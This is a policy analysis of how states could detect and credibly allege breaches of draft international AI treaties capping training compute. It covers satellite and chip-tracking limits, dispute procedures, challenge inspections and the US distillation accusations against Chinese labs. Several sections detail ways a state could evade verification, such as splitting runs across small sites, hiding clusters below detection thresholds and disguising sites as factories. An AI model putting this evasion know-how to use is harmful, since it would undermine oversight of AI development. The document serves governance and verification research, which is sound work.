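Suppose that disclosure would raise the chance of an effective response from 20 to 50 per cent, and that the response is worth twice as much as the source. The expected gain is then 60 per cent of the source's value, so the government should disclose if the chance of losing the source is below 60 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but to make the comparison officials have to state the benefit they expect from disclosure as well as the risk to the source.

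When Baldwin read Soviet telegrams to the House of Commons in 1927, Britain lost a valuable source and Soviet policy did not change, so his disclosure fails this test badly. Kennedy's release of photographs of the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 passes it. The disclosures probably did impair American intelligence collection, as the director of the CIA complained the following March, but Kennedy needed support from the public and other governments within days, and the photographs helped him get it.

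## What secret evidence would lie behind a charge that a state broke an AI agreement?

No government has yet signed a treaty that caps the size of AI training runs or bans certain AI research, so none can accuse another of breaking one. But researchers have drafted such treaties in some detail, and one can work out from the drafts what a breach would look like and which intelligence might reveal it.

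*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest draft AI agreements. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.

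The draft's article on intelligence borrows the ABM Treaty's wording on national technical means, including the promise not to impede them by deliberate concealment. That promise would be hard to apply to AI because every well-run data centre encrypts its traffic and guards its buildings to keep out thieves.

### How large would an illegal training run be?

The level of the cap largely determines whether anyone could see a breach. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, then

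days of training = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals with numerical caps, one at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach each cap.

| Cap | 1,000 H100s (about 1 MW) | 10,000 H100s (about 10 MW) | 100,000 H100s (100 to 150 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
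| 10²⁵ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A state would need one of the world's larger data centres, or several big ones working together, to break the highest cap within a year, but only 1,000 chips and a month to break the lowest. A lower cap is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is much harder to verify.

The problem also gets worse with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability each year to a third of what it was. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take a twenty-seventh as much, and 1,000 chips could train it in about a day. The research ban is meant to slow this trend, but research is the hardest activity to detect.

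### What each kind of intelligence can show

Satellite images are most useful for monitoring large sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts look for a large, flat-roofed hall with rows of backup generators, a substation and clusters of cooling fans. Its case studies in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee found that the companies' announcements did not always match what was on the ground. Images can therefore expose a false statement about construction, but they can't show which chips are inside a building or how many there are.

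Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can, in practice, identify data centres only down to about 10 MW. A site that size usually has cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW site can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container. Their main evidence is a classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the 10 MW limit also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

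Construction is often easier to spot than operation. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Heat from the running cluster would probably not show at the surface except in shallow, calm water, but building it would require pressure vessels from a few known shipyards and one of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships. Repairs would also be a serious problem. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Software could restart the run nearly every time, but on the seabed no one could replace the broken parts without raising the pressure vessel. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

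Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. If a country has 5,000 buildings with a load of the right size, one of which hides an illegal cluster, a screening method that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will flag about 50 of them along with the one that holds the cluster. The accuser also needs the utility's records, which a hostile state won't hand over.

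Even at a known data centre, power use reveals little about the work inside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such measurements would probably not distinguish training from other computing if a state tried to disguise it. They also warn that a state could split one training run among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and each might be too small for satellites to find reliably.

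For these reasons Koopmanschap and Barten would rather track chips than look for buildings. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales and shipping records cover most of the supply. They report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million such chips to the companies that own them, but has located the data centres of only 15 per cent. They think around a million could remain unaccounted for after further tracing. An illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about a thousand chips. Supply records could therefore support a claim that a country has missing chips, but not a claim about how those chips were used.

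The best evidence would come from inside the project. Training logs record how many chips ran and for how long, and messages between engineers might show that they knew the run was illegal. An agency could get these by intercepting communications, breaking into a network or recruiting an employee. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists national intelligence among six methods that might each verify compliance, at least for computing that uses thousands of chips for months, and satellite images as only a supplement. National intelligence has precedents, and a state may be able to use it without the other side's help. But Baker and colleagues are unsure how well it would work, and they note that third parties would find it harder to verify. An ally could examine a satellite image itself but couldn't repeat a break-in to check what the agency found.

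People may reveal a secret project without meaning to. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest watching a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behaviour that might mean they had joined one. Such a change helped alert the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who in 1942 suspected a foreign atomic bomb programme partly because Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue in AI, because companies already leave much of their research unpublished.

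Human sources matter most for the research ban because there may be no other evidence to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two well-known models on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about one server. He calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable, but expects the larger experiments that confirm an idea to be easier to notice. He also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could do the banned work, which gives an agency a manageable list to watch. However, AI systems are taking over a growing share of AI research. A project that needs ten people instead of 200 has far fewer potential informants, and its leaders could more easily work out who had talked.

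### How a training run differs from a weapon

These limits come mostly from the nature of a training run, which differs from the objects of arms control in several ways.

| Feature | Radar, missile or nuclear device | AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| How long the activity can be seen | Years for a building, minutes for a test | Days to months |
| What an outsider can see | The weapon, its launcher or the effects of a test | A data centre, which may be legal |
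| What makes it illegal | Often a physical property, such as location, range or yield | A total number of operations, or a method |
| What remains afterwards | Buildings, debris, damaged rock | Files that someone can delete, alter or copy |
| How to undo it | Destroy the object | Delete every copy of the model |

The row on legality may matter most in a dispute. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, although the two looked alike from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that there is no comparable physical measurement for AI that experts everywhere would accept.

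Digital evidence is also easy to fake. A stolen training log is a text file, so an accuser could have edited it or made it up. An outsider who already distrusts the accuser has little reason to accept it. The accused can delete the original and say it never existed.

The most convincing evidence may be too dangerous to publish. If an intelligence agency stole the illegal model, experts could test it and confirm what it could do. But releasing the model, or the banned algorithm behind it, would give everyone the technology the treaty was supposed to prevent, whereas a photograph of the Krasnoyarsk radar did not help anyone build one. A state alleging a breach of an AI agreement would therefore have a reason for secrecy even if it had no source to protect.

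### Three breaches and their historical parallels

A large data centre that its owner said was for permitted work would resemble the Krasnoyarsk radar, because everyone could see it and the argument would be about its purpose. The state might say that the site forecasts the weather or runs existing models for customers. The accuser would find its case harder to prove than Washington did, because the same chips can do both legal and illegal work, and any evidence of which they are doing is inside the building. The draft by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this problem by banning any sizeable unmonitored cluster, whatever its purpose, so the accuser would need to show only that the chips were there.

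A divided training run could raise a problem much like the 9M729 case, in which the charge depended on whether two tests used the same missile. Suppose a state declares two runs of 6 × 10²³ FLOP each, both below the cap, and says they produced separate models. If the second run secretly started from the model produced by the first, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the state has broken the treaty. It has also exceeded the draft's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. Inspectors might have watched both runs and counted the operations correctly, but the violation would depend on whether the second run started from the first model's file. An agency might know this only from an intercepted message or an engineer.

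An accuser might also infer a violation from what a model can do. Scher suggests testing models for gains in ability that the declared work does not explain. This would be like estimating a missile's range from the size of its fuel tank, but less reliable. A surprisingly good model might come from a secret training run, a banned algorithm, better data or copying a rival's model. These would break different rules, and some might not break any.

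A cluster of about 1,000 chips in an ordinary industrial building would be hard to prove in much the same way as the alleged Chinese nuclear test, a faint tremor near the limit of detection. The accuser might have evidence of a steady 1 MW load, some ordinary-looking chillers and a gap in a dealer's sales records. Each has many innocent explanations, and together they might justify suspicion but hardly a finding of violation. The AI case would also be weaker than the nuclear one, because the CTBTO's monitoring network had its own recording of the tremor and no such network exists for computing.

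### Accusations that governments have already made

Governments have begun to accuse foreign AI developers on evidence they do not fully publish. These charges concern export rules, companies' terms of use and national policy rather than a state's breach of an AI agreement, but they show how a dispute over such a breach might go.

In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters anonymously that the Chinese company DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around American limits on chip exports. The official's evidence included more than 150 references to DeepSeek in Chinese military and defence-industry procurement records, which Reuters could not verify. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800 chips.

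A year later, the US government nearly put DeepSeek on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed organisations. According to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026), the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before President Trump met Xi Jinping. An outsider can't tell from this restraint whether the evidence was weak or strong, because the timing of the meeting explains it either way.

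The most detailed accusations are about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said others had done this to their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its Claude model from 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese laboratories. In April Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo that the government "has information indicating" deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China. PC Gamer, which quoted the memo, reported that the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander". Kratsios said the government would share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

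On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA went much further. Their joint advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and gave details for each. Moonshot, for example, had allegedly distilled 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The advisory also described how the companies hid their requests by spreading them across many accounts, cloud services and resellers.

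The advisory makes at least three claims, and the easiest to believe is that Chinese companies took large amounts of output from American models. This claim is specific, and the American companies' records should show it. But a customer's requests do not show what the customer later did with the answers, so linking the output to a particular Chinese model takes further evidence, perhaps from inside the Chinese company or from similarities between the models.

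The agencies also said that distillation was "the core" of these companies' development strategy, which is harder to establish. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on nearly 15 trillion tokens, so even ten billion would have been less than 0.1 per cent of that. But a small amount of good data can matter greatly in the last stages of training, so the agencies may be right. An outsider would need to see the Chinese companies' training records to know.

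The advisory also challenged DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, saying that it left out the cost of data the company had obtained by distillation (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). DeepSeek had already stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data.

The third claim was that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Neither CyberScoop nor ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports any evidence for it. It may rest on secret intelligence, or the agencies may have reasoned that Beijing could hardly have missed something so large. This claim would matter most under a treaty, because it moves responsibility from a company to a state.

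China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's AI progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry also called them groundless, but mostly defended distillation. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

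The commerce ministry had a point about distillation in general, which the American agencies conceded is common. But that does not rebut the charge that these companies used fraudulent accounts and disguised where their requests came from. No international rule sets a limit on distillation, so the two governments could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether anyone did wrong.

### Evidence in private hands

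In the Cold War cases, the accusing government's agencies usually collected the evidence, and the accused government owned the weapon. In an AI dispute, private companies would hold much of the evidence. American laboratories have records of who used their models, chipmakers know their customers, and cloud companies know who rents their computers.

Company records could help an accuser, because a company can publish them without exposing a spy or a satellite. But companies also need to keep their detection methods secret. If Anthropic revealed exactly how it recognised fraudulent accounts, the people behind them would change their behaviour.

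The companies are also commercial rivals of those they accuse. Chinese models have been winning customers in the United States, and American laboratories would benefit from restrictions on them. On the day the agencies published their advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Texas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Other countries will therefore want to see evidence from someone who is not selling a competing product. The accusation may still be true, and a company has every reason to complain if someone is copying its product.

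They should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a company finds suspicious accounts and tells the government, which then accuses China, the company and the government have provided one piece of evidence between them. The government adds a second only if it has evidence of its own, such as messages an intelligence agency intercepted inside the Chinese company. The public can't tell from the advisory's conclusions how much of the evidence came from the American companies and how much from intelligence.

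Private development also makes it harder to assign blame. Only the Soviet state could have built the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a company could break a cap on training without telling its government. A government that denied the charge might be lying, or it might know less about the company than a foreign agency that had hacked its network. The accuser would need evidence about what officials knew, which satellites and chip records cannot provide.

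## Which procedures could make such a charge credible without exposing sources?

Governments that sign an AI agreement could set rules for accusations before any of them has a source to protect or a violation to hide. Researchers have written far more about detecting breaches than about such rules. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left how to handle disputes to future research, and Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals in 2026, considered only the technical side of enforcement. The most detailed rules are in a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, under which the United States and China would lead a ban on developing superintelligence.

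The draft creates two bodies. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, takes political decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body collects declarations about chips, organises monitoring and receives intelligence from the parties.

### A private forum with deadlines

Under the draft's Article XI, a party that suspects a breach notifies the accused state, the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues adapted this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and shortened the deadline because AI advances faster.

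The draft does not specify how much the accuser must tell the accused. In the INF dispute, the United States withheld the missile's name for more than four years, so Russia could say it did not know what to answer. A better rule would require the notice to identify the suspected site or organisation, the period and the article allegedly broken. An innocent government could then search its own records without the accuser having to hand over any evidence.

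A guilty government would treat the same notice as a warning. A could try to disguise what it knows by asking about several sites at once, which works fairly well if the suspicious site is a declared data centre. If B has 50 of those and A asks about five, a random list would include the suspicious one a tenth of the time, so B might think A had picked it by chance. The disguise works badly for a secret site, because five buildings picked at random from 5,000 would include it only once in a thousand times, and B would conclude that A had a source. In that case A should skip the talks and request an inspection, as the draft allows.

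Private talks also need a deadline. The Standing Consultative Commission could discuss the Krasnoyarsk radar for years because neither side had to produce anything by a particular date. The parties to an agreement could decide in advance that the accuser will share its charge more widely, in steps, if the accused does not answer. For example, the accuser might brief all the other parties after five days, publish the location and the rule allegedly broken after 15, and publish its reasoning after 30, without the details that would identify a source.

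The draft sets deadlines for the accused to answer but none for the accuser to disclose evidence. It requires a public explanation only when a state takes "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to air strikes. That state must announce its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, but it need not publish any evidence.

In the 9M729 dispute, Washington publicly explained the two launchers only after Trump had announced the American withdrawal, more than five years after it first raised the charge with Moscow. Under a 30-day schedule, the explanation would have come out while it could still have helped save the treaty.

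Intelligence agencies would object that they can't promise to publish evidence they have not yet collected. An accused state might also stay silent to see what evidence the accuser would release. The schedule should therefore specify who hears the charge and what kind of fact they hear, without requiring the accuser to reveal its sources. An accuser that could not meet a deadline safely could let it pass, but its finding would then count only as a "concern". That loss of credibility would give its officials a reason to work out early which facts they could release.

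### A technical body that can see the intelligence

The draft gives the technical body a division that receives intelligence and keeps it confidential. Scher and colleagues say the division must be secure enough to convince national agencies that sharing intelligence poses minimal risk to their methods.

Another paragraph of the same article undermines this by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives that bears on compliance. The body "does not filter or withhold" information from them. Read literally, if the United States submitted a report from a spy inside a Chinese laboratory, the body would have to pass it to China. Neither power would submit anything sensitive on those terms. The paragraph is meant to support the two powers' own compliance checks, and seems to have been written without considering that either could be the accused. An exception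 for intelligence about the recipient would fix the problem.

The IAEA's board, which saw American photographs of North Korea in closed session, is a partial precedent for such a body. Baker and colleagues think that an accused state would more easily trust a third party than a rival not to steal its secrets, but a third party would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence that the great powers collect. A possible compromise is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. These interviewers would leave the spying to governments, because an international agency with its own spies would be a new threat to every member.

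A neutral body could also examine evidence from the accused. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a data centre that both sides have checked and that can run confidential computations. B could submit the records of a disputed training run, and the centre would repeat part of the work and release only a verdict. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computers that such checks require "a tall order". The method also works only for sites B admits to having, since B would not submit records from a hidden one.

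### Intelligence as a reason to inspect

An accuser does not have to prove its case with secret intelligence if the intelligence only has to justify a visit. Inspectors who find unregistered chips can publish what they saw, so nobody needs to judge the intelligence itself. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site.

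Under the draft, a party can request an inspection based on "credible information". The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

Under the AI draft, the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. The inspected state also has a say in who the inspectors are. Inspection would in effect be voluntary for the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. The Standing Consultative Commission had the same weakness. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter. As Scher notes, the inspected state has no right to refuse, and the executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The AI draft should at least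 bar the accused state from voting on its own inspection.

Scher also suggests international search warrants, approved by a judge appointed with the host country's consent. The judge could read the intelligence in private and announce only that it met the required standard. Researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments, so a search could find evidence of banned research even where there are few chips to count.

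No state has used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may fear being publicly wrong or receiving a request in return. An AI agreement could reduce the embarrassment by making most inspections random. An inspection prompted by a tip would then look like any other, which would also help hide the source.

The best precedent is the IAEA's request to inspect North Korea's two waste sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also cites Israel's operation against a Syrian reactor, but in that case the procedure failed. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, and the United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008. Syria had cleared the site by the time inspectors arrived that June. They found traces of uranium, but the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been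 a reactor. A government that fears a fast-moving threat may prefer to destroy a site before inspectors can see it. The draft would allow such an attack as a last resort, and in an emergency without trying sanctions first.

Inspections can also serve as cover for espionage, as Iraq complained in the 1990s with some justification. The cap of 20 inspections a year limits this risk, and the inspectors could report only whether they found a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate itself a procedural violation. Proving a refusal requires no secret intelligence. But innocent states sometimes refuse too, so the penalty for refusal should be milder than for an illegal training run.

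### Evidence from a second state, or from a witness

An AI agreement could require any state that endorses a charge to say whether it has its own evidence, has seen the accuser's evidence, or is taking the accuser's word. This would avoid the ambiguity of the Dutch letter on the 9M729. An accuser that wants independent confirmation could give another state only a place and a date.

Few countries could confirm a charge by spying. Harack and colleagues argue that one state cannot reliably learn what another is computing without its cooperation. Commercial records are more promising. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Taiwan or South Korea might therefore be able to help trace chips that B received but never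 registered. Beijing might distrust records from American partners, but it could check their serial numbers against its own.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. This is a reasonable way to make detection likely, but it does less to make an accusation credible, because rivals have good reason to exaggerate each other's violations as well as to look for them.

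Witnesses can sometimes replace secret sources. An engineer who has reached safety can speak openly, as the defectors from the Soviet biological weapons programme eventually did. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. As a possible model for paying them, Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues concede that such rewards could look like paying people to betray their countries. Paid witnesses are also easier to dismiss, so it would help if inspectors could test their claims.

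### Rules without a purpose test, and a way to close the case

The Krasnoyarsk and 9M729 disputes were both partly about purpose. The draft mostly avoids that question by banning hidden clusters whatever they do, and by treating any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. It also requires parties to keep a register of their clusters, update it at least every 90 days and announce chip transfers 14 days ahead.

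Such rules will catch some harmless activity, but an owner can avoid trouble by registering the chips or asking beforehand for an exemption, which the draft allows for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Purpose still matters in two places. The research ban covers work that would "materially advance" superintelligence, which is a matter of judgement. Scher and colleagues would also accept less intrusive monitoring of sensitive military and intelligence data centres, so an accused state might claim that a suspicious site was one of those.

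The accuser should also say at the start what would end the dispute. Washington's demand that Moscow dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar was specific and easy to check, and Moscow eventually met it. The demand that Russia destroy its 9M729 missiles was just as specific, but the United States made no believable promise to stay in the treaty if Russia complied.

Under Article XI, the Council can order more monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions, but the accuser doesn't have to name a remedy when it makes the charge. Choosing a remedy is difficult because a state can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, so demanding such proof would keep the case open forever. The accuser could instead ask B to move the chips to a monitored site, hand over its training records and let inspectors interview the staff. Baker and colleagues also propose that, in extreme cases,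 some or all of the accused's clusters be switched off as a precaution during the investigation. This could be very expensive, and it would cover only the clusters that inspectors knew about.

A violator loses little if it only has to stop, which was Iklé's complaint about arms control in general. The remedy could therefore include a penalty of fixed length, such as a year of extra inspections. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects damage to a violator's reputation to be the main reason for the great powers to comply, unless the signatories hold keys that can shut down each other's AI infrastructure. If so, a public ruling that upheld or dismissed the charge would matter a lot to whichever side was right.

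The accused state might also try to escape by leaving the agreement. The draft requires 12 months' notice and the removal of all large clusters. Finke recommends four months, based on the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. Either period would leave time for an inspection.

### Who would be inside?

Under the draft, any party can raise a concern or request an inspection, but only the Council can approve one. The Council may invite selected countries to join its discussions and see sensitive information, but not to vote. Countries outside the agreement would be denied large AI clusters and could still face Protective Actions. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, and Scher and colleagues point to the one that lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

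*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an international agency of US allies more likely than one that includes China. It cites US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to American chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. The United States could share intelligence about China with an agency of allies at less risk, but the agency could not inspect anything in China. China would probably give its conclusions little weight, as Russia did with NATO's statements on the 9M729 missile.

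Finke assumes a wider membership, made up of the NATO countries and China. This would bring in China, the state most likely to be accused, but most of the other members would be allies of the United States, its most likely accuser. Both powers would find a ruling easier to accept if some of the judges came from countries allied with neither, such as Brazil or India.

### One case, from tip to inspection

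Suppose states A and B have signed an agreement like the draft. B hides 1,000 H100s in an industrial building and starts a training run that will pass the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after 29 days. On day 6 an engineer at the site secretly tells A, whose agencies check the story and are confident of the address by day 10.

The run has then used about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so B won't break the cap until day 29. But B has already broken two other rules by hiding the chips and failing to report a run of more than 10²² FLOP. A should accuse B of hiding the chips, because inspectors can confirm that by looking.

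**Bare accusation.** A could announce on day 10 that B is conducting a forbidden run. B's leaders, if they know about the run, would start looking for the informant, though they could not tell how much A had learned. A's allies and the public would have only A's word. On the earlier illustrative figures for an accuser with no ulterior motive, an outsider who had thought a violation 10 per cent likely would now think it 50 per cent likely. The announcement takes a day but does not oblige B to do anything, so B could deny the charge and finish the run on day 29. A would then have put its source at risk for little gain.

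**Private briefing.** A could instead give B the address in confidence on day 10. The draft gives B until day 15, when the run is about half finished, to explain. An innocent B could open the building that afternoon, but a guilty B would learn that the informant was one of perhaps 40 people who knew the address. It could also move the evidence, since 1,000 H100s fill about 125 servers, which weigh about 16 tonnes and would fit in one or two lorries. The Council would know about the complaint, but A's other allies would know only what A told them, and the public would know nothing. If B lied, A would have exposed the engineer to the one government able to punish its source, and nobody else would have seen any evidence.

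**Triggered inspection.** A could ask the Council for an inspection on day 10 without warning B. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so this example assumes it takes two days. B would then have to open the building by day 13, when the run is 45 per cent complete. If B is not on the Council, it would not learn until day 12 that A knows the address. B could still wipe the files, but it could hardly remove 16 tonnes of servers while officials watched the exits.

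If the inspectors find the chips, they can check them against the register and publish the result. A's allies and the public would have evidence that did not depend on A's honesty or on its source. If the inspectors find an unrelated business, such as a bakery, they clear B, and other governments will trust A less next time. An empty hall with new cooling equipment and a 1 MW power supply would justify further questions, but not a finding of violation.

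The engineer would still be in danger, because B could ask who had known the address. A should try to get the engineer and any family out before the inspectors arrive.

B might also refuse, or use its veto if it sits on the Council. Suppose that 95 per cent of guilty governments would refuse to open a single building, and 20 per cent of innocent ones would. An ally that had thought the charge 50 per cent likely to be true should raise its estimate to 83 per cent after a refusal. The refusal would strengthen A's case, but it would not stop the run.

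In this example, seven days pass between the engineer's tip and the inspection: four for A's checks, two for the Council and one for access. If A first waits five days for B's explanation, the total is 12 days. The table shows the latest day of the run on which a tip could arrive and still leave time for inspectors to enter before the run ends.

| Chips and cap | Length of run | Latest useful tip, direct inspection | Latest useful tip, talks first |
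|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s, 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | Day 22 | Day 17 |
| 10,000 H100s, 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | None | None |
| 100,000 H100s, 10²⁴ FLOP | 7 hours | None | None |
| 100,000 H100s, 10²⁷ FLOP | 290 days | Day 283 | Day 278 |

With 10,000 hidden chips and the draft's low cap, the training run would be over before A had finished checking the tip. The draft relies on finding the large clusters at the start and putting inspectors inside them, so that only small ones stay hidden. If a large cluster stayed hidden, a late inspection could still prove that B had broken the registration rule, but B would already have the model, and a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

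B might still have a copy of a half-trained model even after the inspection on day 13. B would need about 1,000 chips for another 16 days to finish training it, so A should insist that the chips in the building be moved to a monitored site.
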